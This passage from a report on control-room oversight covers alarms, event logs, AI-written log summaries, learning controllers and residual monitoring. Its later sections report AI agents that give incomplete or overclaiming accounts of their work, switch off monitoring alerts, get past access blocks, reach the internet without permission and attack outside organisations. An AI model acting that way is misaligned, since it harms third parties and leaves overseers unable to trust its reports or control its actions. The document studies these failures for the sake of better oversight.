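The observers' notes suggest some reasons. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that several participants did not notice the AI adviser's suggestions at first. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had no time to read a full procedure. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two contradicted each other and stopped following the AI.

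The adviser had therefore become one more thing to monitor. Its advice largely repeated the procedures in different words, and participants under pressure had to work out whether the differences mattered. A company could avoid this by building the advice into the procedure, for example by marking the steps that apply to the current fault.

During the alarm flood, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none did. Some may have distrusted the instruction, but a sounding alarm is also hard to ignore. If people can't follow a direct order to ignore the other alarms, a coloured priority label won't be enough either, so the software has to silence minor alarms during a flood.

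#### Predicting who will respond correctly

In their 2025 study, Amazu and colleagues mainly wanted to predict whether an operator would deal with an alarm correctly, using records a plant already keeps. Eye trackers and brain sensors can reveal overload, but few operators would wear them every day. The researchers instead used alarm counts, acknowledgements, response times and the number of screens opened, together with the scenario and the group.

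The Bayesian network, the better model, classified 89.5 per cent of cases correctly. It identified 78 per cent of the errors, and 84 per cent of its error predictions were right. The number of alarms was the most informative measure. How fast people first reacted was not useful for prediction.

A model that always predicted success would have been right in about 72 per cent of the test cases, because participants succeeded that often. Most errors happened in the flood. A rule that predicted failure in every flood and success everywhere else would be right about 82 per cent of the time, going by the network's success estimates. The behavioural records therefore account for perhaps seven points of the 89.5 per cent accuracy.

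"Prediction" is also too strong a word for the result, because the model used totals from whole runs. A run that goes badly sets off more alarms, so the alarm count may reflect an error that has already happened. In the flood scenario, the "response time" was the time of the participant's last action before the temperature shot up, which nobody can know beforehand. To be useful in a control room, a model would have to warn staff using only the first few minutes of data, and researchers would have to test it on licensed operators.

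Suppliers already sell software that is supposed to warn operators before an alarm goes off. Honeywell, which makes control systems, claims 5 to 10 minutes' warning, but this is its own result from a pilot. Ten extra minutes would more than double the time available at the tank that overflows 7.5 minutes after its alarm. Whether operators would use that time depends on how many of the warnings are false. If only one in 22 were real, operators would doubt these warnings as well.

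## What can staff learn from status logs and automated summaries?

When a company removes needless alarms from its alarm list, most of those signals go to the event log, a time-stamped record of state changes, commands and messages. Operators use the alarm list to decide what to do now, while both they and the engineers use the log to work out what happened and in what order.

The order of logged events matters because a cause has to come before its effect. During the Iberian collapse, generators in Badajoz disconnected about a second before others in five provinces. If the clock in Badajoz had run two seconds fast, the log would have put the two losses in the wrong order. Investigators of the 2003 North American blackout found that some time stamps were wrong because some recording computers had fallen behind and some clocks did not match the national time standard. They had to start with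 the events that had reliable times and fit the others around them. A log that runs late also misleads staff on duty, as the alarm printer at Three Mile Island did. Equipment should therefore time-stamp each event where it happens, using a clock synchronised with the rest of the network.

Logs also omit events that engineers did not think worth recording. The Swedish turbine operators, for example, searched their event list for the brief lapse that had made a light blink, but did not find it.

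### An order without a reply

This invented log covers about 40 minutes at the water tank:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 01:58:12 | Controller | Inlet valve ordered to 80 per cent |
| 01:59:09 | Valve switch | Inlet valve at 80 per cent |
| 02:14:31 | Controller | Restarted after loss of power |
| 02:14:40 | Controller | Mode changed from automatic to manual |
| 02:30:00 | Night program | Inlet valve ordered to close |
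| 02:30:02 | SCADA | Order delivered to controller |
| 02:31:15 | Supply pump 2 | Started on schedule |
| 02:35:00 | Controller | Self-test passed |

None of the eight entries reports a fault, but a missing entry is evidence of one. The first two entries show that the valve takes about a minute to move, so "Inlet valve closed" should have appeared by about 02:31. It never did, because the controller was in manual mode after its restart and did not carry out the program's order.

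If the tank was 75 per cent full at 02:30, with 46 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 40 flowing out, the level would reach the 85 per cent alarm at 04:10. An operator who spotted the missing line would have known over an hour and a half before the alarm.

People are poor at noticing missing log entries. In 1980, the psychologists Joseph Newman, William Wolff and Eliot Hearst showed that adults learn a distinction much more easily when the presence of a particular feature marks the right answer than when its absence does. A log makes gaps even harder to notice because the next entry appears where the missing one should have been. FirstEnergy's operators had a similar problem in 2003, when new alarms stopped appearing on their alarm list.

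Software can use a timer to detect a missing reply. The order to close the inlet valve starts the timer, and the confirmation cancels it. If no confirmation arrives within 75 seconds, the software logs "No confirmation that inlet valve closed" and raises an alarm, so the missing reply appears as an entry that staff can see.

The check can also raise a false alarm when the network loses a confirmation. Suppose thirty tanks each receive 200 valve orders a day, 6,000 in all. Staff would get about three false alarms every five days if the network lost one confirmation in 10,000, and six a day if it lost one in 1,000. The software can avoid most of these by requesting the valve's current position before it raises the alarm.

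### The flight plan that stopped two systems

A missing acknowledgement prolonged the failure of the UK's flight-plan system on 28 August 2023. NATS, which runs air traffic control over the UK, described the events in the final report of its investigation. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) gives the findings of an outside panel appointed by the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA).

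At 08:32 the system received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and had to work out where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. The route passed Devil's Lake in North Dakota and, after leaving the UK, Deauville in France. Both have the code DVL. The software used the American one as the exit point, so the aircraft appeared to leave the UK before it had arrived. The system stopped itself, as its designers intended, to keep wrong data away from controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and also stopped, less than 20 seconds after the plan first arrived.

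Staff at NATS knew immediately that automatic processing had stopped, because both the engineers and the flight-plan staff received alerts. They then needed more than four hours to find out how to restart it. Each of the four levels of engineering support could see or understand something different.

| Support level | Joined | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| 1: engineers on site, who cover dozens of systems | 08:32 | Alerts that processing had stopped, and a log entry from which they could tell that there was a problem and when it had occurred, but not which flight plan had caused it |
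| 2: specialist on call | 09:06 remotely, 11:47 on site | Access to more diagnostic tools and logs, but restarts kept failing |
| 3: design expert | 11:53 | Detailed logs, requested at 12:26, which contained a fault message the expert had never seen before |
| 4: the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft | 12:39 | The same logs, from which it could tell that one message was arriving again and again |

The repetition came from a separate message switch, which kept each flight plan until the processing system acknowledged it. The stopped system couldn't acknowledge the plan, so whenever engineers re-established the connection, the switch sent the same plan, which stopped the system again. Staff had set up a queue to hold back new plans and believed that no data was getting through, so they ruled out a single bad flight plan and looked for a more complicated fault. A log entry such as "Plan sent again,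 still no acknowledgement", visible to the engineers on site, would have contradicted their belief that no data was getting through.

Nineteen minutes after joining, at 12:58, the supplier told the switch operator how to isolate the plan. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27. Until then, staff typed in flight plans by hand at about 60 an hour, compared with the usual 700 to 800 at busy times. The CAA estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others.

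Clearer log entries would have removed only part of the delay. The panel also blamed the specialist's 90-minute journey, the practice of calling in one support level after another, and the lack of a single person in charge. Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that nobody could reasonably have expected NATS's engineers to find the cause without its help. The company had supplied both the switch and the processing system and knew how they worked together, while NATS's documents mostly described one system at a time.

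### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

Messages at the American stockbroker Knight Capital identified a fault an hour and a half before it did serious damage, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock exchanges, but missed the eighth. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

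From 08:01 on 1 August, an internal system at Knight emailed a group of staff messages that named the order router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 09:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading opened, the eighth server began to send orders without accounting for earlier ones that had already gone through. Knight had received 212 customer orders for it to process. In 45 minutes the router sent millions of orders, and Knight bought and sold more than 397 million shares. The company lost over $460 million.

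The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the loss by including the emails in its monitoring. This is probably right, though it is easier to see in hindsight. The order does not give the number of similar emails that staff received on an ordinary day. The word "disabled" may also have reassured anyone who knew that Knight had retired the function.

Senior staff noticed large holdings building up as soon as the market opened. Their position monitor raised no alarms, so it relied entirely on somebody watching it. It also did not display limits, so a viewer had to know that the account's limit was $2 million, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected trades from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where these had come from. While they searched, the router kept trading, because Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. In one attempt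 to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, as the flow balance at the water tank compares outflow with inflow. With 212 orders going in and thousands coming out, such a check could have stopped the router within seconds, even if nobody knew what Power Peg was.

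### Summaries written by software

Nobody can read a large log line by line during an emergency. At one line a second, 56,000 lines would take more than 15 hours. Companies therefore want software to summarise logs, and many now use large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on such tools, mentions shift handovers and incident reports as common uses.

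A model given the log in the table above might write:

> Tank 4's controller restarted at 02:14 after losing power and passed its self-test. At 02:30 the night program closed the inlet valve.

This invented summary reads well, but its second sentence is false. The night program sent the valve a command to close, but the log doesn't show that the valve closed. The summary also omits the change to manual mode, which explains why the valve stayed open. An operator starting a shift with this summary would have less reason to check the valve than one with no summary.

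*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested how well 14 language models summarise logs. The researchers work for Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. Companies rarely share their logs, so the researchers generated an artificial log from each of 90 published accounts of real computer failures, with an average of 56,000 entries per log. Each model had to write up the incident, including its phases, its cause and the evidence, and another model compared the result with a reference summary. The best models reconstructed the overall sequence of events well, but were weaker at following the failure in detail and at supporting their claims with evidence, both of which an engineer needs to check the summary.

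Each log in the benchmark contained a failure, and the model was asked to describe one. The benchmark therefore does not show whether a model would notice trouble in a log that everybody thought was routine, or how often it would report an incident when none had occurred. *LLM4Log* adds that the quality of a summary depends heavily on which part of the log the model receives. If somebody selects only entries marked as errors, the model never receives the eight lines from the tank.

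#### Gaps in the log

Language models, like people, have trouble noticing missing information. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models a document and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. They did poorly, although a simple program could have found the missing parts by comparing the two texts. Newer models may do better. But a control room has no complete copy of the log to compare with, so its task is harder than the test's.

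*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found a related weakness in models that check medical notes for omissions. A model can quote a wrong dose, but it has no text to quote when something is missing. Markers placed at the gaps had helped the models in *AbsenceBench*, but a checker can't place them without already knowing where the gaps are. Listing everything that should be there and looking for each item in turn can help.

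Control-room engineers know which orders should produce a confirmation, so timers can log an entry for each confirmation that doesn't arrive. A language model can then summarise a log that includes the missing confirmations.

#### Do readers check?

There is little evidence on how people in operations centres use log summaries. Some of the closest comes from security operations centres, where analysts watch computer networks for attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a field study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to the language model GPT-4 over ten months, or only about seven per analyst per month. The survey also describes a small evaluation from another study, in which an assistant built on a language model shortened investigations by 37 per cent.

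The survey also describes LogPrompt, a 2024 system that explains log entries in plain language. Six experts rated its explanations 4.19 to 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness and readability. On a separate task, finding anomalies in a log as it came in, its best score was 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This low score doesn't necessarily mean the explanations the experts rated were wrong, but their ratings are little evidence of whether the system can find a fault.

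Engineers who had to act on summaries during real outages were more sceptical. According to *Log-Insight* (2026), a report on a tool for diagnosing software failures, they hesitated to use the tool until each diagnosis came with figures they could check. For example, one figure showed that a particular machine's address appeared in 15.3 per cent of the error logs and in none of the logs of successful requests, which engineers could confirm in the database before acting. They said they used the figures even when they trusted the diagnosis. This evidence comes from the operations team's comments to the tool's developers and does not show whether the checks prevented mistakes.

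People may not use evidence well even when they have it. In three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people found the step-by-step records of AI agents cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. A control room could test its own summaries by planting a false sentence in some during training and counting how many operators catch it.

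### When a system reports on its own work

A summary is even weaker evidence when the system that did the work also wrote it. If a controller has misread its mode, for example, its report will probably contain the same mistake. A position switch on the valve detects the valve's position independently of the controller.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' reports on their work with independent records. The study covered 5,851 sessions in which developers had used these agents, which are AI programs that write and edit software. When an agent finishes, it writes a message about what it has done. The software around it separately logs every file it opens and every command it runs, and these logs contained 355,942 actions. The agents' messages referred to about one in eleven of them. A model given only the message reconstructed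 roughly a fifth of the log.

Any summary leaves things out, and a developer doesn't need a list of every file an agent has opened. But the agents' messages were no more complete in sessions where a person later had to correct the work, which is more worrying. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its message tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. In a control room, this would make reports least reliable when a system departs from its plan, which is when operators most need them.

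Some reports also claim too much. *MCAIR* (2026) studies agents that fail a task but report that they have completed it, and treats this as a mismatch with the record, not as proof that the agent intended to deceive. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23 per cent of the episodes where an agent had gone against what the developer wanted. Because this percentage is based only on those episodes, not on all sessions, it does not show how often agents' reports are wrong.

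Having a second model check the first one's report is unreliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether the log supported the agents' claims, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, but the human reader accepted only 36. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an independent record can add to a system's own reports. Suppose an automatic system fails to carry out 5 per cent of its orders, and reports success for all the orders it completes and for 60 per cent of those it doesn't. When it reports success, the chance that the order has failed is still about 1 in 33. Now suppose the operator instead checks a position switch that wrongly shows success in only 1 per cent of the failures. When the switch shows success, the chance of failure is about 1 in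 1,900.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had switched off alerts in an internal monitoring system (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). A company should therefore store a system's log where that system has no permission to change it, and have a separate program raise an alarm if entries stop arriving.

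## What changes when the controller is a learning system or an AI agent?

The controllers in the previous sections mostly follow rules that an engineer wrote. A learning controller develops its own rules by finding which actions led to good results in past records, in a simulator or on the plant itself. An AI agent, usually built on a large language model, receives a goal and chooses the steps towards it, including which software to use. Operators can still compare levels with flows and orders with positions, but they no longer have a written rule for what the controller should do next.

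### Where AI acts and where it advises

AI already controls some equipment without a person approving each action. In 2018, Google let a learning system run the cooling in several of its data centres. In early 2022, another learning system controlled a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days, setting valves that operators had adjusted by hand. The company adopted it for regular use the next year.

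In recent years, AI has also begun to adjust heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings and to move electricity use to cheaper hours, according to RAND, an American research institute. When RAND's researchers modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe, the AI for heating and cooling more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent. Heating and cooling suit a learning controller because temperatures change slowly and an older control system can take over.

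Projects that would bring AI closer to controlling power grids are at an early stage. The US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects in July 2026, several of them for grid operations. Nearly all are first-phase studies testing whether an approach works, according to the trade magazine POWER. In one, Siemens Energy and its partners are building a prototype that recommends switching actions to relieve grid congestion and ranks them by risk. Operators review each recommendation before anyone acts on it. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes AI agents that run simulations for engineers and trainee operators rather than act on the live grid.

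Yggdrasil, a Norwegian oil and gas project, is further from autonomous operation than its publicity suggests. Aker BP plans to start production in 2027 and to run three platforms, more than 150 kilometres offshore, from a control room in Stavanger. Gerhard Koch, a vice president of the supplier Siemens Energy, writes in POWER that the project's AI will give planners and operators alerts, priority lists and shift plans. Starting up the platforms with one button is an ambition. Two of the three will normally have nobody on board, so staff may have to send a technician by helicopter to check a stuck gauge.

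### One decision in a data centre

Google's 2018 description of its cooling system shows how a learning controller can act on its own while conventional equipment limits what it does:

1. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks, which are programs tuned on past data, predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. The system discarded settings whose effect it could not predict with confidence and settings that would break the operators' safety limits. From the rest, it chose those that would use the least energy.
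4. It sent them to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them.
5. If the AI broke a limit or the connection failed, conventional rules took over, with a smooth transition. Operators could also switch to those rules at any time.

These checks protect the equipment, but they can also hide a deteriorating controller. Suppose the local system normally rejects two of the AI's proposals a day, but rejects forty a day after a technician replaces a sensor. The server rooms stay cool, so a screen that shows only temperatures gives no sign of the problem. An operator who can see the daily count of rejections can call an engineer before a bad proposal gets through.

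Falling back to conventional rules can itself cause problems, because the plant may be in a state those rules would never have produced, perhaps with unusually cold water and half the pumps stopped. The operator has to know that the switch has happened and why.

Google described its safeguards in more detail than its screens. An operator supervising such a system might need a panel like this one, with invented values:

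| Part of the panel | Content |
|---|---|
| In control | AI since 06:10 yesterday; conventional rules ready |
| Last decision | 02:15: water temperature target lowered from 10 to 8 degrees |
| Conventional rules would choose | 10 degrees |
| Forecast | Cooling power falls from 900 to 840 kilowatts by 02:45 |
| Result so far | 868 kilowatts at 02:30; forecast for that time 870 |
| Rejected proposals | 2 today; usual range 0 to 4 |
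| Fallback | Conventional rules take over after 10 minutes without contact |

The operator can see from the third row that the decision is unusual, and from the fifth that it is working as predicted. The panel should be next to the server-room temperatures, because the crews at Halden noticed fewer plant deviations when separate displays showed them more about the automatic start-up system.

### Why faults are harder to recognise

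#### A good decision can look like a fault

One of Google's operators said that the system had learned to take advantage of winter weather by making colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Someone who did not know this could easily have mistaken the cold water for a fault.

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes a more extreme case from a competition on a simulated grid. An attack on a high-voltage line at six in the morning overloaded smaller lines nearby, and only one learning agent kept the grid running that day. It took 20 actions in four hours, some in combined sequences of three to five. Human operators find sequences of more than three actions hard to study, and experts struggled to analyse the agent's moves afterwards. Someone watching live would have had about 12 minutes to judge each action. The organisers considered such an agent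 better suited to assisting operators than to running a network.

Unfamiliar actions also make an operator's own checks less reliable. Suppose an operator compares each valve order with the one they would have given, using a 4-point threshold. Suppose also that, with a conventional controller, this check performs the same as the level check in the first section, catching 69 per cent of faults and raising false alarms in 2.3 per cent of checks. If a learning controller's orders vary twice as much when it is working properly, the same check catches 60 per cent of faults and raises false alarms in 16 per cent of checks. After some weeks of false alarms at this rate, most people would stop questioning the orders.

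#### Behaviour can drift

A controller that keeps learning can change without anyone editing it. Even one that no longer learns can get worse as the plant moves away from the conditions in its training data, for example when pipes clog or a company installs new servers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that signs of trouble in AI systems may drift over time or emerge only when somebody combines many results.

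Operators mostly compare today's readings with yesterday's, which is a poor way to catch slow change. If a controller lowers the average water temperature by 0.05 degrees a week, nobody on shift will notice, but after a year the water will be 2.6 degrees colder. Comparing the temperature with that of the same month in the controller's first year would show the drop.

Results can also stay good while the controller takes more actions to achieve them. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested an AI agent that relieves congestion on a small simulated grid, while a second program introduced disturbances. With one disturbance program, the agent's scores on three measures fell below 30 per cent of normal, which would be hard to miss. With another, the agent earned the same reward but took more actions to do so. An operator who watched only the line loads would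 have seen little wrong, just as a level controller can mask a leak by keeping the level steady, but a count of the agent's actions per hour would have shown the difference.

#### An explanation can be readable and false

An engineer can look up the rule that made a conventional controller close a valve. A neural network calculates its output from a very large number of values adjusted during training, so it has no such rule to look up. Companies can add an explanation, but it usually comes from a simpler model that imitates the controller or from a language model that describes what the controller did. Either kind of explanation can differ from the calculation that moved the valve.

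A simplified explanation may match the controller's behaviour on nearly all ordinary days but fail in the unusual conditions when an operator needs it. The coding agents in the previous section had a similar weakness, because their messages resembled the plan more closely when their work had departed from it.

Engineers can test an explanation by changing the input given as the reason. If the panel shows an outdoor temperature of 3 degrees as the reason for the cold water, they can run a copy of the controller with 15 degrees instead. If the copy still outputs a command for cold water, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. This test takes time and requires a safe copy of the controller, so it suits an engineer in the days after a strange decision better than an operator during one. Gaube and colleagues also warn that explanations and transparency do not guarantee that people understand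 a system or intervene reliably.

Experience helped British signallers predict where their automatic route-setting would make poor decisions. Operators can also learn to predict some of a learning controller's poor decisions, but retraining may change where these occur. A company should therefore tell operators when it retrains a controller and show them examples of what has changed.

### When many companies use AI on one grid

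An operator may have to deal with several learning systems at once, some of which belong to other companies. In a RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens to a power grid as more of the companies on it adopt AI. The players in the simulation generate power or buy it for groups of customers. Each tries to maximise its own profit, but all lose if supply and demand don't match.

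In each round, the simulation picks one player at random to revise its choice, such as how much power to generate. The player usually takes the best option but sometimes a worse one, with

probability of action a = exp(T × u(a)) ÷ sum of exp(T × u(b)) over all available actions b.

Here u is the player's payoff and T is how strongly the player prefers high payoffs. Players with AI could choose any action, while the others could choose only actions close to their current one. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each mix of players.

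The combined payoff rose slowly and steadily when there were few AI players. With more, it peaked sooner, but more of the simulations then slid towards a much worse state. An AI player occasionally made a large, inefficient move that the next player often could not offset. The other players made small moves, so their mistakes were small too, which steadied the grid.

A longer list of options makes a poor choice more likely under this formula. If each inferior action is about 0.7 per cent as likely as the best one, a player with two inferior options picks one of them 1.3 per cent of the time. With a hundred, the player does so 40 per cent of the time. The effect is smaller in the simulation, where very bad actions are much less likely than slightly bad ones.

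Three other advantages of AI did not have this effect: faster decisions, more reliable communications, and choosing the best option more often. When Tapia and colleagues limited the AI players to small moves as well, the simulations settled into a stable state, though a less profitable one than the best mixed groups had reached.

The result is a reason for caution, but it rests on one simplified model. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier study they built on. In their version, some simulations fell into the poorer state even before they added AI. The working paper gives the most stable mix as three AI players of each type in one place and six in another, and it has not been formally peer reviewed.

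The simulation includes no control-room staff and doesn't model anyone trying to understand another player's moves. The players without AI had too little room to compensate. RAND's article for general readers goes beyond this when it says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves.

Tapia and colleagues suggest limiting what AI may do or keeping it to less critical positions. Limits can also help operators notice faults. If a controller may change a valve by at most 5 percentage points at a time, the operator can immediately treat a jump of 30 points as a fault rather than a clever decision. But the controller then needs six steps to make a 30-point change, which an emergency may require.

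### Comparing the plant with a forecast

Nobody can list every action a learning controller might properly take, so checking whether its actions have the expected effect is often easier. Software subtracts a plant model's prediction of a measurement from the actual reading, and the difference is called a residual. Water at 8 degrees may surprise the operator, but the residual for cooling power stays near zero if the power falls as predicted.

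Suppose cooling power normally varies around its forecast with a standard deviation of 20 kilowatts. Dividing each difference between actual and forecast power by 20 gives a standardised residual, r, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a heat exchanger clogs and the plant needs 20 kilowatts more than predicted, the average residual rises to 1. But a healthy plant produces residuals at least that high 16 per cent of the time, so a single such reading is weak evidence of a fault.

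The CUSUM method (short for "cumulative sum") adds up the evidence from successive readings:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + r_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h.

The sum S starts at 0. Each new reading adds its residual minus an allowance, k, which makes the sum fall back towards zero while the plant is healthy. The sum can't go below zero, so a long healthy period does not build up credit that would delay a later alarm. The usual settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. Here they are applied to ten invented readings after the heat exchanger clogs:

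| Minutes | Residual r | Sum S |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 20 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 35 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 40 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| 45 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 6.0 (alarm) |

None of these readings is remarkable, since the highest is only 2.1 standard deviations above the forecast. According to published tables, detecting a shift of this size takes 10.4 samples on average, or 52 minutes at one sample every five minutes. A shift half as large takes about 38 samples, or more than three hours, and one twice as large takes four, or 20 minutes. An ordinary alarm on single readings, set to give equally few false alarms, would take more than four hours on average to detect the clogged exchanger.

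#### The price in false alarms

The tables also show how often a healthy plant triggers the alarm. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this happens on average once every 930 samples, or about every three days. Catching readings below the forecast as well requires a second sum, which doubles the rate to one false alarm every 465 samples, or 39 hours. Thirty such controllers would together produce an average of one false alarm every 78 minutes.

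Raising h reduces false alarms much faster than it delays detection. The figures below are for one controller and one direction. Those for h = 8 and h = 10 come from a standard approximation.

| Alarm limit h | Average time to detect a shift of 1 | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52 minutes | 3 days |
| 8 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 2 months |
| 10 | 1 hour 42 minutes | 16 months |

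Most companies should accept the extra 50 minutes for a clogged heat exchanger. But even the lowest limit here is too slow for a tank that overflows in 15 minutes, so the company needs more frequent samples or a separate high-level switch.

These intervals assume that each residual is independent of the one before, which is rarely true of temperatures. If the forecast doesn't allow for a humid afternoon, every reading may be slightly above the forecast for hours, and the alarm will sound much more often than the tables indicate. An engineer should therefore run the method on several months of records from a healthy plant before choosing h.

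#### What the forecast can't reveal

A forecast can help staff detect a fault only if the fault doesn't affect the forecast. If the controller and the forecasting model both use a stuck sensor, their outputs may match while the plant overheats. If the model retrains every night on recent data, it gradually learns to treat a clogged heat exchanger as normal, and the residual returns to zero without a repair. A company can keep a frozen copy of the original model to compare with the current one.

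An unusual decision can also take the plant into conditions for which the model has little data, making its forecasts least reliable when the operator most wants to use them. A display can mark such forecasts as uncertain, but the operator then has to rely on independent measurements and the fixed safety limits.

A controller can also pursue a poor goal with predictable results. RAND mentions that an AI could improve the grid's performance by diverting energy from older, less efficient homes. Every residual would be close to zero even though people in those homes were cold. To detect this, staff have to monitor the outcome they care about, such as how many homes are short of heat, as well as check the forecast.

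### What overseers need in order to monitor AI

An alarm from a residual monitor still has to reach someone who knows how to respond. Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came from a seminar of researchers in several fields, treat monitoring as signal detection and give three preconditions for its success. The third column applies these preconditions to the cooling plant.

| Precondition | Question | At the cooling plant |
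|---|---|---|
| Information availability | Do overseers have the right information in time? | Forecasts, rejected proposals and fallbacks appear in the control room as well as in an engineer's log |
| Information detection | Can they notice the relevant signs? | A residual alarm with few false alarms, and training in which signs matter |
| Information interpretation | Do they understand the signs correctly? | Recorded examples of odd but good decisions and of real faults, with a written limit for switching the AI off |

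A company can fail at one of these and do well at the others. FirstEnergy's operators lacked information, while Enbridge's staff had it and misinterpreted it.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight among people who work on different timescales. Someone on duty can correct a single output, developers can look for drift in weeks of data, and compliance staff can enforce legal duties. This suits learning controllers, because an operator on an eight-hour shift is unlikely to notice a change that happens over a year. The division works only if the developers tell the control room what they find, which the IT staff at FirstEnergy did not do.

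Noticing a problem helps only if the overseer can act on it, so the framework also requires that the overseer have the authority, skill and willingness to step in, and that a workable intervention exist. An operator who is allowed to switch off the AI but has not run the plant without it for two years has the authority but may no longer have the skill.

The framework is a reasoned checklist rather than a tested method. Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it helped clarify who was responsible for what, but this does not show that staff who use it detect more faults. They also warn that people may be unable to oversee several interacting agents in real time.

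### How long three AI-agent incidents went unnoticed

Detection times are known for three incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents acted outside their permitted tasks. All three happened during tests or evaluations, two at OpenAI and one at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Incident | Began | Recognised | Delay | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 18 June | August | 6 to 11 weeks | OpenAI, during a review of its models' activity |
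| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, by OpenAI | 9 days | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI after a security alert |
| AISI's test runs | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days | AISI's general security monitoring |

#### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent got past blocks on the portal while looking for information on public spending on medicines. The company spotted this in August while checking its models for misaligned behaviour, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the first access. It emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Checking the inbox more often could have saved hours at most, whereas OpenAI took weeks to detect the access and investigate it before sending the email.

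#### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other companies, detected the attack and ended it two days later without knowing who was behind it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings. On 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the same type of evaluation that later led to the attack. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. After another alert on 5 July, the company took the affected system offline. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet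 again the next day.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know at the time how significant the agents' messages were. The alert of 27 June met the first two of Gaube and colleagues' preconditions, because the information was available and staff noticed it. But the staff misjudged what it meant, and the engineers at Optus missed their chance to act for the same reason.

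The alert that finally led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the runs more than five and a half hours later, at 17:37, and in the meantime the agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved, and Hugging Face confirmed the connection.

OpenAI engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, but only of the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that ends before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI also says that the automatic review it uses in its products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. It tested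 this only on runs it already knew to be bad, so the test doesn't measure how many false alarms staff would have had to handle.

#### AISI's test runs

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unapproved action against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

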